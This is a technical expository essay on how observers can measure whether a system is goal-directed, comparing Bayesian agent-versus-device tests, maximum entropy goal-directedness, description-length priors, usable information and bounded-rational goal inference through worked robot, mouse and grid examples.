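A device responds to its last move and to what is in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. That makes 24 situations, and there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ ways to assign one of four moves to each. The device mixture also allows for exceptions. It begins with no preference among the moves in any situation and learns from what the triangle does. If one situation comes up six times and the triangle makes the same move each time, the mixture gives those six moves a likelihood of 1/84, compared with 1/4,096 for random guessing.

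Such likelihoods quickly become tiny, so the results are easier to read as negative natural logarithms, where a lower number means a better fit.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |
| Changing goal, switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 |
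| Changing goal, switching not allowed | 64.49 | 92.14 |

To convert a pair of scores into a probability, the observer first raises e to the difference between them, which gives the odds. For the straight path, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 944. The odds that the triangle is an agent are therefore about 944 to 1, a probability of 0.999.

The slow route is even stronger evidence of a goal, with a difference of 11.49, although the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the balloon makes up for the poor route. A triangle that wasn't pursuing the balloon would have been unlikely to reach it.

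The circles lasted 25 steps, over which random guessing would score 34.66. The four goals therefore predict this path worse than guessing, while a simple reactive rule predicts it very well. In the path with a change of goal, the triangle sets out for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. If the observer assumes a single fixed goal, this path looks so inefficient that the device description wins by about 28. If the observer allows goals to change, the agent description wins by about 34. The path was the same in both cases, so the result changed only because the observer made a different assumption about whether goals can change.

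For the triangle that turns at walls, the evidence overwhelmingly favors a simple rule over goals involving the four balloons, but not necessarily over every goal. The posterior printed in the paper corresponds to a log-likelihood difference of 17.24, but the two printed log-likelihoods differ by 25.46, which gives odds of about 10¹¹ to 1. Even an observer who had thought agents a million times as common as devices would call this triangle a device. But Orseau and colleagues mention that one might be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, and the mixture didn't include that goal. The result would be more convincing if it had.

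### The mopping robot as a device

The corridor robot is a small example of the same problem. It went two steps east and two steps back five times, then three steps east to the fork and one step north. Suppose the observer considers devices that respond to their last two moves and to whether a wall is ahead.

After two steps east with no wall ahead, the robot turned back five times and carried on once. Averaged over every possible tendency to turn back, the likelihood of this record is 5! × 1! / 7!, or 1/42. Three other situations came up five times each, and the robot made the same move every time a given situation recurred, so each has a likelihood of 1/6. The first two moves have a likelihood of ½ each, because the device has no record to use, and the turn at the fork has a likelihood of ⅓. Multiplying these likelihoods gives 1/108,864, a score of 11.60.

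If the robot was heading for room A, it made the best move 14 times out of 24, so the likelihood is 1/(25 × 1,961,256). For B and C, the turn north was one of two equally bad moves at the fork, so the observer halves their likelihoods. Averaging the three likelihoods gives a score of 18.17, slightly worse than the 17.04 for guessing at random. The probability that the robot is a device is about 0.999.

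This is an improvement on inverse planning alone, which was 90 per cent sure that the robot was going to A. The observer now has a rule that predicts the back-and-forth movement and no longer believes in a false destination. But the robot did have a goal, which was to mop the floor. The observer classified it as a device because that goal was not on its list, so "device" here means only that the listed rules explained the movement better than the listed goals did.

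### What a near-tie means

If the robot goes straight to the fork and turns north, the comparison is much less decisive. The device likelihood is 1/24, or 0.042, and the agent likelihood is 0.108, the average of 0.20 for A, 0.025 for B and 0.10 for C. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore only 0.72. C has a higher likelihood than B because the average over ε includes robots that almost always make the wrong move, and this robot moved away from C at every step. Four moves are too few to distinguish the two descriptions reliably, but an observer can keep watching to get a firmer answer.

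Watching the thermostat for longer may not help the observer choose between the rule and the goal. If both predict the same behaviour, their likelihoods will stay close however long the record becomes. A posterior of 0.5 then means that the two descriptions are about equally useful, not that the thermostat is half an agent or that some hidden fact about it remains to be found. The observer can use whichever description is more convenient.

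The problem with the random path is different, because both descriptions fit it worse than random guessing. They score 141.64 and 144.11, while guessing among four possible moves for 100 steps gives a better score of 138.63. The probability that the triangle is a device still comes out at 0.92, because Bayes' rule again rescales two poor fits to add up to 1. The observer should compare both raw scores with the score for guessing before considering the posterior.

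### Measuring a goal against chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better than chance one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system is optimising a given reward function. Because the comparison is with chance, MEG doesn't require a list of mechanisms.

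The observer begins by deciding which variables are the system's choices and which outcomes the reward depends on. An agent with this goal might be skilful or clumsy, so the observer considers every level of average reward that is attainable. For each level, the observer takes the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible, which avoids building in any further assumptions. MEG is the score of whichever of these policies best predicts the system:

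MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( ln π′(choice | what the system observes) − ln(1/n) ) ]

π is the system's policy, π′ is one of the model policies, n is the number of options, and the sum runs over all the choices. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

In a Markov decision problem, these model policies have almost the same form as Baker and colleagues' planner, including the reliability number β. The algorithm guesses β and works out the matching policy. It then raises β if the real system earns more reward on average than the model does, and lowers β if the system earns less. It repeats these steps until the average rewards match. The search can't get stuck at a local optimum, so it finds the best β.

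MacDermott and colleagues consider a mouse with cheese on its left or right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and the reward is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best model also gives the mouse an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese, which requires a β of ln 2, or about 0.69. The model's average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random between the two directions gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

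A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the system's performance is to be an accident. They suggest adding a minus sign if an observer wants to distinguish pursuit from avoidance.

MEG treats the stone and the thermostat differently from Orseau and colleagues' comparison. If an observer regards the stone as having only one option at each moment, the stone's MEG is zero, since ln 1 = 0. A thermostat that always makes the uniquely best choice between heating and not heating gets the maximum score. A simple rule would predict the thermostat just as well, but this doesn't affect the score because MEG doesn't include a comparison with that rule. A high score therefore shows that the goal predicts the behavior well, but not that the observer needs the goal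 to predict it.

### Known and unknown rewards

If the observer doesn't know the reward function, the algorithm can search for one that predicts the system's behavior well. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns in which an agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge. At each step, the wind has a 0.3 chance of blowing the agent one square closer to the cliff.

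MacDermott and colleagues first gave the agent a goal area of one square, then enlarged it to two, three and four, and measured the MEG of an optimal policy each time. Measured against the true reward, the scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. A larger target is easier to hit by accident, so hitting it is generally weaker evidence of a goal. When the algorithm had to find a reward function itself, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35. The researchers explain that the agent always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so attributing a goal of reaching only that part predicted its behaviour better than attributing the wider goal it was built to pursue.

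They also tested policies that usually made the best move but sometimes chose another at random. At an ε of 0.1, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the reward that the algorithm found. One likely reason is that the model assumes agents make fewer mistakes where a mistake would lose more reward, while these agents were as likely to make one beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, a wrong assumption about how the agent makes mistakes was enough to hide most of the evidence for the correct goal, even in a small world where the researchers knew that goal.

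The search for an unknown reward can stop at a suboptimal solution, so the score it finds is only a lower bound. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the choice of variables can produce almost any answer. If the reward may depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the goal of doing exactly what it does fits perfectly. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own output text would be uninformative. But if the observer leaves out the outcome the system is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

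### What the observer has to supply

An observer can make Orseau and colleagues' comparison from one recorded history if it includes the system's inputs, but also needs a list of mechanisms, a list of goals, a prior over each, and a model of the environment good enough to plan in. The grid example used short lists that suited the setting. For a more general version, Orseau and colleagues suggest mixtures of all computable devices, weighted by the length or running time of their programs.

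An observer can measure MEG without knowing the system's mechanisms, but recorded behaviour is not enough. The observer must also be able to run other policies in the same environment and see what they achieve. The result applies only to the situations the system encounters, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG after deliberate changes to the environment might help, since other researchers already define agents by how they adapt to such changes.

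An observer who can see inside the system can test a goal description without comparing predictions. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) use the system's internal dynamics to check whether its internal states can serve as beliefs about the hidden parts of a specified decision problem, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs. This check would not require choosing between the thermostat's two descriptions. Comparing predictions is still useful, as long as the observer remembers McGregor and colleagues' point about mechanisms and doesn't conclude that the goal description is false because the mechanistic one predicts better.

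In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) look for a method that needs less computation, partly because Orseau and colleagues had tested theirs only in small grids. They ask how much more likely one is to get a given policy by picking a random reward function and solving for a near-optimal policy than by picking a policy at random. They train a classifier on examples of both kinds instead of calculating this ratio. In random decision problems with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies seldom did. The classifier is easier to run, but like MEG, it is limited because a policy can be far from random without having a goal.

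### Goals, abilities and frames

Everything so far measures how well the system does, or appears to do, at reaching an outcome. A weak chess player who is desperate to win will score lower than a strong one who hardly cares. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this objection to both methods and propose a measure that takes ability into account:

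GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the system's abilities − random result)

Suppose a system has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the system's measured skill at judging heights would allow 18 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm. It scores 0.5 because it achieved half of the improvement over chance that its skill allowed. Everitt and colleagues tested language models on tasks of this kind in March and April 2025. They measured each ability separately and simulated what a model would achieve by using those abilities fully. Most of the models fell short, often because they took too few measurements of the blocks. The score separates effort from skill, but the experimenters had told the models what to build, so the method can't help an observer who doesn't yet know whether a system has a goal.

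Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a more basic objection to MEG in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. If a mouse is in a grid without any cheese, all behaviours are equally good at getting cheese, so MEG scores them all zero. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. That score seems right if zero means "no evidence" rather than "no goal", since the observer can still test for the goal by adding cheese and watching the mouse again.

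Their point about precision is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any piece, a piece to eat now or just an end to its hunger, and all these goals predict the same run. They also describe two mice that choose their moves at the same time. Each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do, so the observer can't work out either mouse's best moves separately, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

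Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a system fits a formal model, not an objective property of the system. *Agents and Devices* had already presented its probability as subjective, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a similar claim about agency in general. But once an observer has fixed the candidates, the environment and the planner, the observer no longer controls how well each description predicts. For example, an observer cannot make the four balloons predict the path of the triangle that turned at walls. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that agency comes in degrees and that goals and beliefs still need a mathematical definition, so there is no agreed standard for choosing the frame.

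*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines these behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internal representations. In the behavioural tests, a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigated a grid to a goal square. In one version the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. This could be described as a second, weaker goal of collecting keys, or as a mechanism that moves it towards objects that are usually useful. Comparing the two would require a version of Orseau and colleagues' test with both descriptions on its lists.

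Arghal and colleagues then trained separate programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that looks like a mistake on the real grid may therefore be sensible on the model's map. In that case, an observer who scores the move against the real grid will underestimate how well the goal explains it.

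## How the observer's language and computing power change the answer

The observer's verdict of "device" or "agent" can change when the observer adds one goal to the list. Considering every possible goal at once does not solve this problem, because some goal always fits a deterministic system perfectly, whatever the system does.

### A goal for every deterministic policy

A policy is deterministic if it gives exactly one action for every sequence of sensor readings. McGregor and colleagues show that every such policy does better than all others for some combination of a goal and a believed environment. The believed environment is the one the observer supposes the system believes it is in, and it need not resemble the real one.

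McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove this in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, by constructing the environment. The goal is to succeed at least once. Sensor readings arrive at random, and each step has a ¾ chance of success if the system has done exactly what the policy prescribes so far. After its first deviation, the system enters an environment they call "doom", where success never occurs.

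A system that follows the policy forever can fail only by missing at every step. The chance of missing n times in a row is (¼)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the system succeeds with probability 1. A system that follows the policy for nine actions and deviates on the tenth gets only ten chances to succeed, so it fails with probability (¼)¹⁰, or about one in a million. That tiny loss is enough to make the original policy the only optimal one.

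Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of ¾. If success were certain at the first step, many policies would tie, because only one success counts and later actions would make no difference. The random readings also help prevent ties. If some reading could never occur, two policies that differed only in their response to it would do equally well.

Unless a system has limited memory, a policy that sometimes tosses a coin can't be uniquely optimal, because the policy's success rate is an average over the policies it mixes, and at least one of those must do as well as the average. McGregor and colleagues show how limited memory changes this by adapting a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits, but can't remember whether he has passed one. If he always continues or always turns off, he is certain to fail. If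 he continues with probability p, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which peaks at ¼ when p is ½. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore his unique best policy, although an observer who didn't know about his memory problem would probably mistake his choices for noise.

McGregor and colleagues call their result, in a sense, a "no-go theorem". An observer can't pick out the agents by asking which systems behave optimally for some goal, because every deterministic system does. They see this as a challenge for tests like Orseau and colleagues', and a test that looks only at fit does fail. But the goal in the construction amounts to "do exactly what this policy says", so an observer has to write out the policy to state it. Since some goal description always exists, an observer can judge it only by how hard it is to state or how useful it is. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such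 a goal would often be a useful explanation of a real agent, but they admit that their framework has no way to rank one attribution above another.

### Two observers and one robot

An observer can rank descriptions by length. It measures each description in bits and gives it a prior weight of 2^(−length), so every extra bit halves the weight.

Suppose a robot is travelling clockwise around an empty rectangular room, keeping to the walls. Two observers watch it make 100 moves, and both consider the same two descriptions. One describes a goal, "reach the four corners in clockwise order, each as quickly as possible". The other describes a mechanism, "keep going until there is a wall ahead, then turn right". Both descriptions predict every move with certainty, so their likelihoods are equal and which one an observer favours depends only on the prior weights.

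Both observers have the same list of 1,024 goals, so picking one takes 10 bits. The first observer has worked with cleaning robots and has stored 32 common rules, including the one this robot follows, so specifying the mechanism takes 5 bits. The second has no such rule stored and has to write a table. The robot's last move was in one of four directions, and there either is or isn't a wall ahead, which makes eight situations. Choosing one of four moves takes 2 bits for each situation, so the table takes 16 bits.

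| | Goal | Mechanism | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer with the stored rule | 10 bits | 5 bits | 32 to 1 for the mechanism |
| Observer who writes a table | 10 bits | 16 bits | 64 to 1 for the goal |

One observer is 97 per cent sure that the mechanism describes the system better than the goal does, the other is 98 per cent sure of the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. The all-purpose goal from the theorem wouldn't help either of them, because "do exactly what this table says" takes slightly longer to state than the table itself.

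As with the thermostat, watching for longer won't help, but it would if the goal description allowed for one mistake in ten moves. Each correct move would then multiply the odds in favor of the goal by 0.9, and the second observer would start to favor the mechanism after 40 moves. After 100, the odds would be nearly 600 to 1 for the mechanism.

### The shortest program and its language

The lengths in this example depend on what each observer has stored. A more general measure is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has very low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings of a million random bits can't be printed by any program much shorter than the string itself.

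The measure still depends on the programming language. According to the *invariance theorem*, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, review, it depends on the language only up to a constant:

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

K₁ and K₂ are the complexities of the string x in two languages that can each express any computation. They differ by at most a constant C, which depends on the languages but not on x, because a programmer can write an interpreter for either language in the other. Any program in one language then works in the other with the interpreter's length added.

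This is reassuring if the data are plentiful and the descriptions make different predictions, because the evidence keeps growing while C stays the same. In the version with slips, 40 moves were enough to overcome a 6-bit difference in length. But the theorem doesn't help when the record is short. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, the theorem allows two observers to start with odds that differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The robot's observers differ by only 11 bits in the length of one description, and that is enough to reverse the conclusion. If the descriptions make identical predictions, as in the original example, the choice of language determines which one an observer favors, however long the record becomes.

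A bounded observer also has trouble finding the shortest program. Finding a short program proves that the complexity is at most that program's length. But Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal system has some limit L beyond which it can't prove a lower bound on any particular string's complexity. So an observer with a good goal description of a complicated system usually can't prove that there is no shorter mechanism.

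### Mechanisms that contain a planner

The general version of Orseau and colleagues' test includes every computable device, each weighted by 2^(−length), which is a form of *Solomonoff's prior*. If one of these devices describes the system correctly, the mixture's total loss relative to that device is at most the device's length in bits, so the observer doesn't need to know in advance what kind of mechanism to look for.

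But a list of all programs includes programs that plan. One of them takes any goal, solves the planning problem and outputs the best move. Orseau and colleagues call this an interpreter for agents. To describe an agent as a device, the observer needs only the goal and the interpreter. Suppose the goal of winning at Go takes 300 bits to state, rules included, and the interpreter takes 500. The observer can then describe a perfect player as a device in about 800 bits, so the agent description can never be more than about 500 bits shorter, however many games the observer watches.

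The theorem about deterministic policies gives a similar result in the other direction. An observer can describe any deterministic device as an agent by adding "the goal is to do exactly this", which again lengthens the description by a fixed amount. If computing time isn't counted, either kind of description can be converted into the other with a bounded increase in length.

A program that played perfect Go by searching every continuation would be short, but it would take far too long to choose its first move. A *speed prior* accounts for running time by giving slow programs less weight. In a simple version, the observer divides each program's weight by the number of steps it takes, so doubling the running time lowers the weight as much as adding one bit to the program's length. Orseau and colleagues note that this greatly weakens the invariance theorem, because an imitation that is only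 slightly longer may be enormously slower.

Suppose the second observer of the robot needs 128 times as many steps to plan a move as to look one up in the table. That adds 7 bits to the goal, for a total of 17 against the table's 16. The odds were 64 to 1 in favor of the goal and are now 2 to 1 in favor of the table, although the observer has learned nothing new about the robot.

The observer has to penalise both devices and agents for computing time. Orseau and colleagues warn that if devices are penalised for their running time but agents are not penalised for planning, everything may look like an agent. For example, if the first observer's 5-bit rule takes 64 steps to run, the time penalty adds 6 bits, bringing the total to 11, and the 10-bit goal becomes the more probable explanation. They suggest compensating by squaring the weight of each goal, which is equivalent to doubling its length.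 The goal then counts as 20 bits, and the odds are 512 to 1 in favour of the mechanism. This correction is rough because it penalises goals that take long to state, not goals that take long to plan for. Penalising the planning time itself seems better. Orseau and colleagues also mention a prior that would depend on the observer's own computational limits and background knowledge, and the robot's two observers have priors of this kind.

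### Comparing a behaviour with its goal

*Telos* is a proposed measure of how much an observer saves by describing an agent's purpose and not its procedure. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* defines it using two lengths. The behaviour complexity is the length of the shortest program that gets from the agent's inputs and memory to its actions. The utility complexity is the length of the shortest program for a utility function that the agent's behaviour already optimises, where a utility function gives a score to each history of inputs and actions. Then

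telos = behaviour complexity + C − utility complexity

where C is the fixed cost of turning a behaviour into the goal of behaving that way.

A utility function that always returns 0 would make this measure useless without a correction, because it is extremely short and every behaviour optimises it. The proposal therefore adds to the utility complexity the number of bits needed to pick out the agent's behaviour from all those that optimise the function. For the always-zero function, that is nearly the whole behaviour complexity, so the observer saves nothing. For the robot in the rectangular room, a goal of circling in either direction leaves two equally good routes, so specifying clockwise takes one more bit.

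The essay's example of very high telos is an imaginary AI that maximises paperclip production. It responds to obstacles in endlessly varied ways, but the description of its goal is barely longer than a program that recognises paperclips. A pocket calculator has almost no telos, because the goal "give the right answer to each sum" is as complicated as its behaviour. The essay puts people somewhere in between.

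If the interpreter for agents can do the paperclip maximiser's planning, then the interpreter and the goal together describe all the maximiser's behaviour. The complexity of that behaviour is then at most their combined length, so the maximiser's telos can't exceed a constant. The essay's definition may avoid this strict limit, because it assumes an ideal form of prediction that no program can carry out. A bounded observer could avoid it more simply by counting only programs that run fast enough to use. The maximiser's behaviour would then be complex in the sense the example needs.

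In the comments, a reader objects that some behaviour doesn't fit any utility function. An agent might always go from state 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1, as the robot does with its corners, and no scoring of the states can make each one better than the last. The essay's author replies that the function can score whole histories, so it can score histories higher if 2 always follows 1. The reader answers that a function fitted only to past observations implies nothing about the next move. This is true, but the robot's goal avoids the problem because it specifies the order of future visits as well as past ones.

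### How much use a goal is to an observer

The length of a goal is what an observer pays for it. *Usable information* measures what the observer gets in return. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with the set V of predictive models that an observer is able to use. For each prediction, they take the model in V with the lowest average value of −log₂(probability of what happens), and call that average the observer's uncertainty, H_V. The usable information that X gives about Y is the reduction in uncertainty:

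I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose the corridor robot is at the fork and equally likely to turn north or south, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Its work order names room A or room B, and it turns the right way with probability 0.9. An observer who reads the order has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, so the order provides 0.53 bits of information about the turn. If the order is encrypted and no model in V can decrypt it, it provides almost no usable information. In Claude Shannon's standard theory, which puts no limit on the observer's computing power, the encrypted order still provides 0.53 bits. Shannon's theory also includes a theorem that processing data can never add to the information in it. This theorem does not hold for Xu and colleagues' measure, because decrypting the order creates usable information.

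*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as a generalisation of Shannon information that depends on the observer, and distinguishes its average from its value in a single case, which can be negative. If the robot turns the way its order suggests, the observer gains log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, from reading the order. If the robot slips, the observer loses 2.32 bits and would have done better to ignore the order.

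By this measure, "it wants to win at Go" provides a lot of usable information to a strong player and very little to a beginner. But Xu and colleagues use the best model in V without requiring the observer to know which one is best. Moses's definition of knowledge had the same gap, since it required only that a suitable algorithm exist. Xu and colleagues partly fill this gap by showing how to estimate usable information from samples, with limits on the error if V isn't too rich.

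Finzi and colleagues ask how much structure there is for a bounded observer to learn. The observer considers only programs that run within a time limit T, and chooses the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data X using the program. When their sum is smallest, Finzi and colleagues call the first term *epiplexity* and the second *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure this observer can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random. In the room with two observers, both descriptions predict every move, so nothing looks random. If those two descriptions are the only candidates, epiplexity is 5 bits for the observer with the stored rule and 10 bits for the other.

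A good pseudorandom number generator might expand a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits. For an observer with unlimited time, the output contains only 128 bits of randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, it contains almost a million, and almost no structure. If a robot chose its turns with this generator, such an observer could find no goal or mechanism that predicted them much better than chance.

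Limited computing power can also give an observer more to learn. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power can run the rules, but one without time for that does better to learn what kinds of objects emerge, such as the "gliders" that travel across the grid, and how they behave. A description of these objects can be longer than the rules that produce them. Dennett's intentional stance saves effort in a similar way.

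*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to markets and points out that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse if the learner has the simulator's code. The robot's observers differ in the same way, because one already has the rule and the other has to construct it. But epiplexity counts structure of every kind, so it can't show whether the structure is a goal or a mechanism. Searching through all programs is intractable, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, which makes the estimates depend on the networks they use.

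### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard think not, and some of their arguments concern cases where optimal behaviour looks exactly like random behaviour. They replace the cheese in the mouse's grid with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole then depends on how the observer sets up the model and on what it means to "affect" an outcome. In another example, one of two mice moves away from the cheese. It may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse can't tell which without knowing how its rival makes decisions.

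They also argue that anyone who follows Dennett has to give up objective measurement, because several interpretations can be equally valid as long as each predicts successfully. They accept the measures as tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* extends the argument to where the system ends and what counts as the source of its actions. Suppose the robot's motor only drives it forward, and a sloping bumper makes it turn when it hits a wall. An observer who counts the bumper as part of the robot sees a system that turns right at walls, while one who counts only the motor sees a system that always does the same thing.

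The two observers in the rectangular room are good evidence for Rajcic and Søgaard's view. They confidently disagree even though they have the same record and the same two candidates, and no measurement of the robot's path could show either to be wrong. But, as with the triangle and the balloons, neither observer could choose its verdict, because the odds follow from what each has stored.

Dennett defends a position between the two extremes in *Real Patterns* (1991). He holds that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Listing the robot's 100 moves takes 200 bits, at 2 bits each. The descriptions of 5, 10 and 16 bits are all far shorter, so by this test the goal and the mechanism both capture something real. Dennett accepts that two people may find different patterns in the same data and both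 predict well enough to profit from them. He thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right.

A pattern can depend on the observer's language and computing power and still be more than an opinion. Dennett's *True Believers* shows why with imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They could predict each movement a stockbroker makes in placing an order, but they would not see that many other movements, or a spoken instruction, would have placed the same order. In another example, a human overhears a woman on the phone learning that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and asking him to pick up wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian can make the same prediction only after a vast calculation, and has no idea how the human managed without one.

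A Martian watching the robot would predict all 100 moves correctly by calculating what its motors do, but would miss that a robot with quite different motors could trace the same circuit for the same reason. The goal and the turning rule both express that fact, so the Martian example supports the claim that there is a pattern but doesn't show that the pattern is a goal. The rule and the goal would predict different moves if somebody put a box against the wall, but nothing like that happened during the 100 moves. The rule would send the robot off into the room, while the goal would take it round the box and on to the corner.

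A realist about goals could reply that some descriptions are better for every efficient observer. This is plausible when one description requires far less memory or computation than the other. An observer who can play Go well would prefer the mechanistic description of a strong Go network only if they already had most of the network's parameters stored. The result about pseudorandom generators similarly holds for every polynomial-time observer without the seed.

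The reply doesn't work for the robot. The realist might say that the first observer is cheating and should count the bits needed to state the stored rule. Describing the mechanism would then take both observers at least 16 bits, and both would prefer the goal. But they also started with a list of 1,024 goals and the ability to plan, and counting the bits for those could reverse the result again. No language is neutral, because every language makes some things shorter to say than others. The realist is right about differences too large for any likely stock of knowledge to make up. But an 11-bit difference can come from what two people happen to know, so Dennett's view fits the robot better.

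## Separating what a system wants from how well it plans

The robot in the rectangular room never made a wrong move, but most systems make mistakes. So far the observer has usually treated these mistakes as random slips, though they can also come from poor planning. A robot that doesn't look far enough ahead will make the same bad choice whenever it meets the same problem, and an observer who expects random slips may wrongly conclude that the robot wants something else.

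### A failed plan that reveals its goal

Suppose room A now has two locked doors, one behind the other, while room B has only one. Each key works only once. The robot is at the fork with one key, and a spare lies one step south, on the way to B. A robot that wants A should first go south for the spare, and a robot that wants B should go south anyway. This robot turns north, uses its key on A's outer door and gets stuck in front of the inner one.

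An observer who assumes that the robot plans perfectly but slips one time in ten learns nothing about its goal from the turn north. Turning north is a mistake for either goal, so the likelihood is 0.1 for both, and if the rooms were equally probable before, they still are. Suppose instead the observer thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the robot stopped planning before it got as far as the inner door. If such a robot wants A, it turns north with probability 0.9. The likelihood for A is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, against 0.1 for B, and the probability of A rises to 0.81. The failed plan is good evidence of the goal because a short-sighted robot is much more likely to make this mistake if it wants A than if it wants B.

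Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) turn this idea into a general method in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*.

1. The agent has a goal, which the observer draws from a prior.
2. If the agent has no plan for its present situation, it draws a search budget, which is the number of situations it will examine before it stops planning. In their tests the average was 38.
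3. It searches for a plan, favouring situations where f, the cost so far plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance, is low. It picks each one with probability proportional to e^(−f/γ).
4. When the budget runs out, it adopts the plan that leads to the last situation it picked, even if that is only part of the way to the goal.
5. It follows this plan until the plan ends or something unexpected happens, and then plans again.

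With γ set to 0.1, the agent is about 22,000 times less likely to choose a situation that looks one step worse. The search therefore nearly always picks the option that looks best, and most failures come from the small budget and the rough estimate of distance. For example, an estimate that ignores locked doors makes a spot just outside A look very promising.

To find the probability of a goal, the observer would have to add up the probabilities of every plan the agent could have made for it, and there are far too many. The inference method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, instead keeps a limited number of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. With every new observation, it extends only the plans that have run out, then reweights each guess by how well it predicted the agent's position. A guess that is one square off has its weight cut by a factor of about 3,000 relative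 to an exact one. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, the method copies those and drops the rest. For badly flawed plans, it also sometimes tries a new goal or replans from the point where a guess diverged from the agent's behaviour.

Inferring an agent's goal takes less computation when the agent plans only a little at a time, because the observer can plan the same way. If the agent plans perfectly, the observer has to find the best route to every candidate goal from every position.

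### Accuracy and running time

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method in a maze where an agent uses keys to reach one of three gems. In one run, the agent ignored two keys it needed for the blue gem and walked up to the first door in the way. At that point, two steps before the agent wasted its only key on the door, the method rated blue as the most probable goal. They compared it with an inverse reinforcement learning method that assumes random slips, much like Baker and colleagues' planner. That method rated red as most probable and continued to do so, because once the key was gone the agent could not reach any gem, and its later moves gave the method no further evidence. A plan recognition method, in which a path's probability falls exponentially with its extra length over the best path, finally gave all three gems equal probability.

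People also judged ten such paths. The method's answers correlated with the average human judgement at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for inverse reinforcement learning, although the sample was tiny (eight people according to the main text, five according to the supplement).

The next table covers agents that planned in the limited way the method assumes. Each cell gives the share of cases in which the true goal ranked highest three-quarters of the way through the path, then the average computing time per step in seconds.

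| Task | Limited planner | Inverse RL | Inverse RL with the paths in advance | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 0.67; 2.3 | 0.92; 0.2 | 0.79; 0.2 | 1.00; 7.7 |
| Keys and gems, 3 goals | 0.70; 0.9 | 0.33; 133 | 0.75; 6.3 | 0.83; 3.1 |
| Spelling with blocks, 5 goals | 0.97; 4.4 | 0.53; 61 | 0.93; 2.1 | 1.00; 39 |
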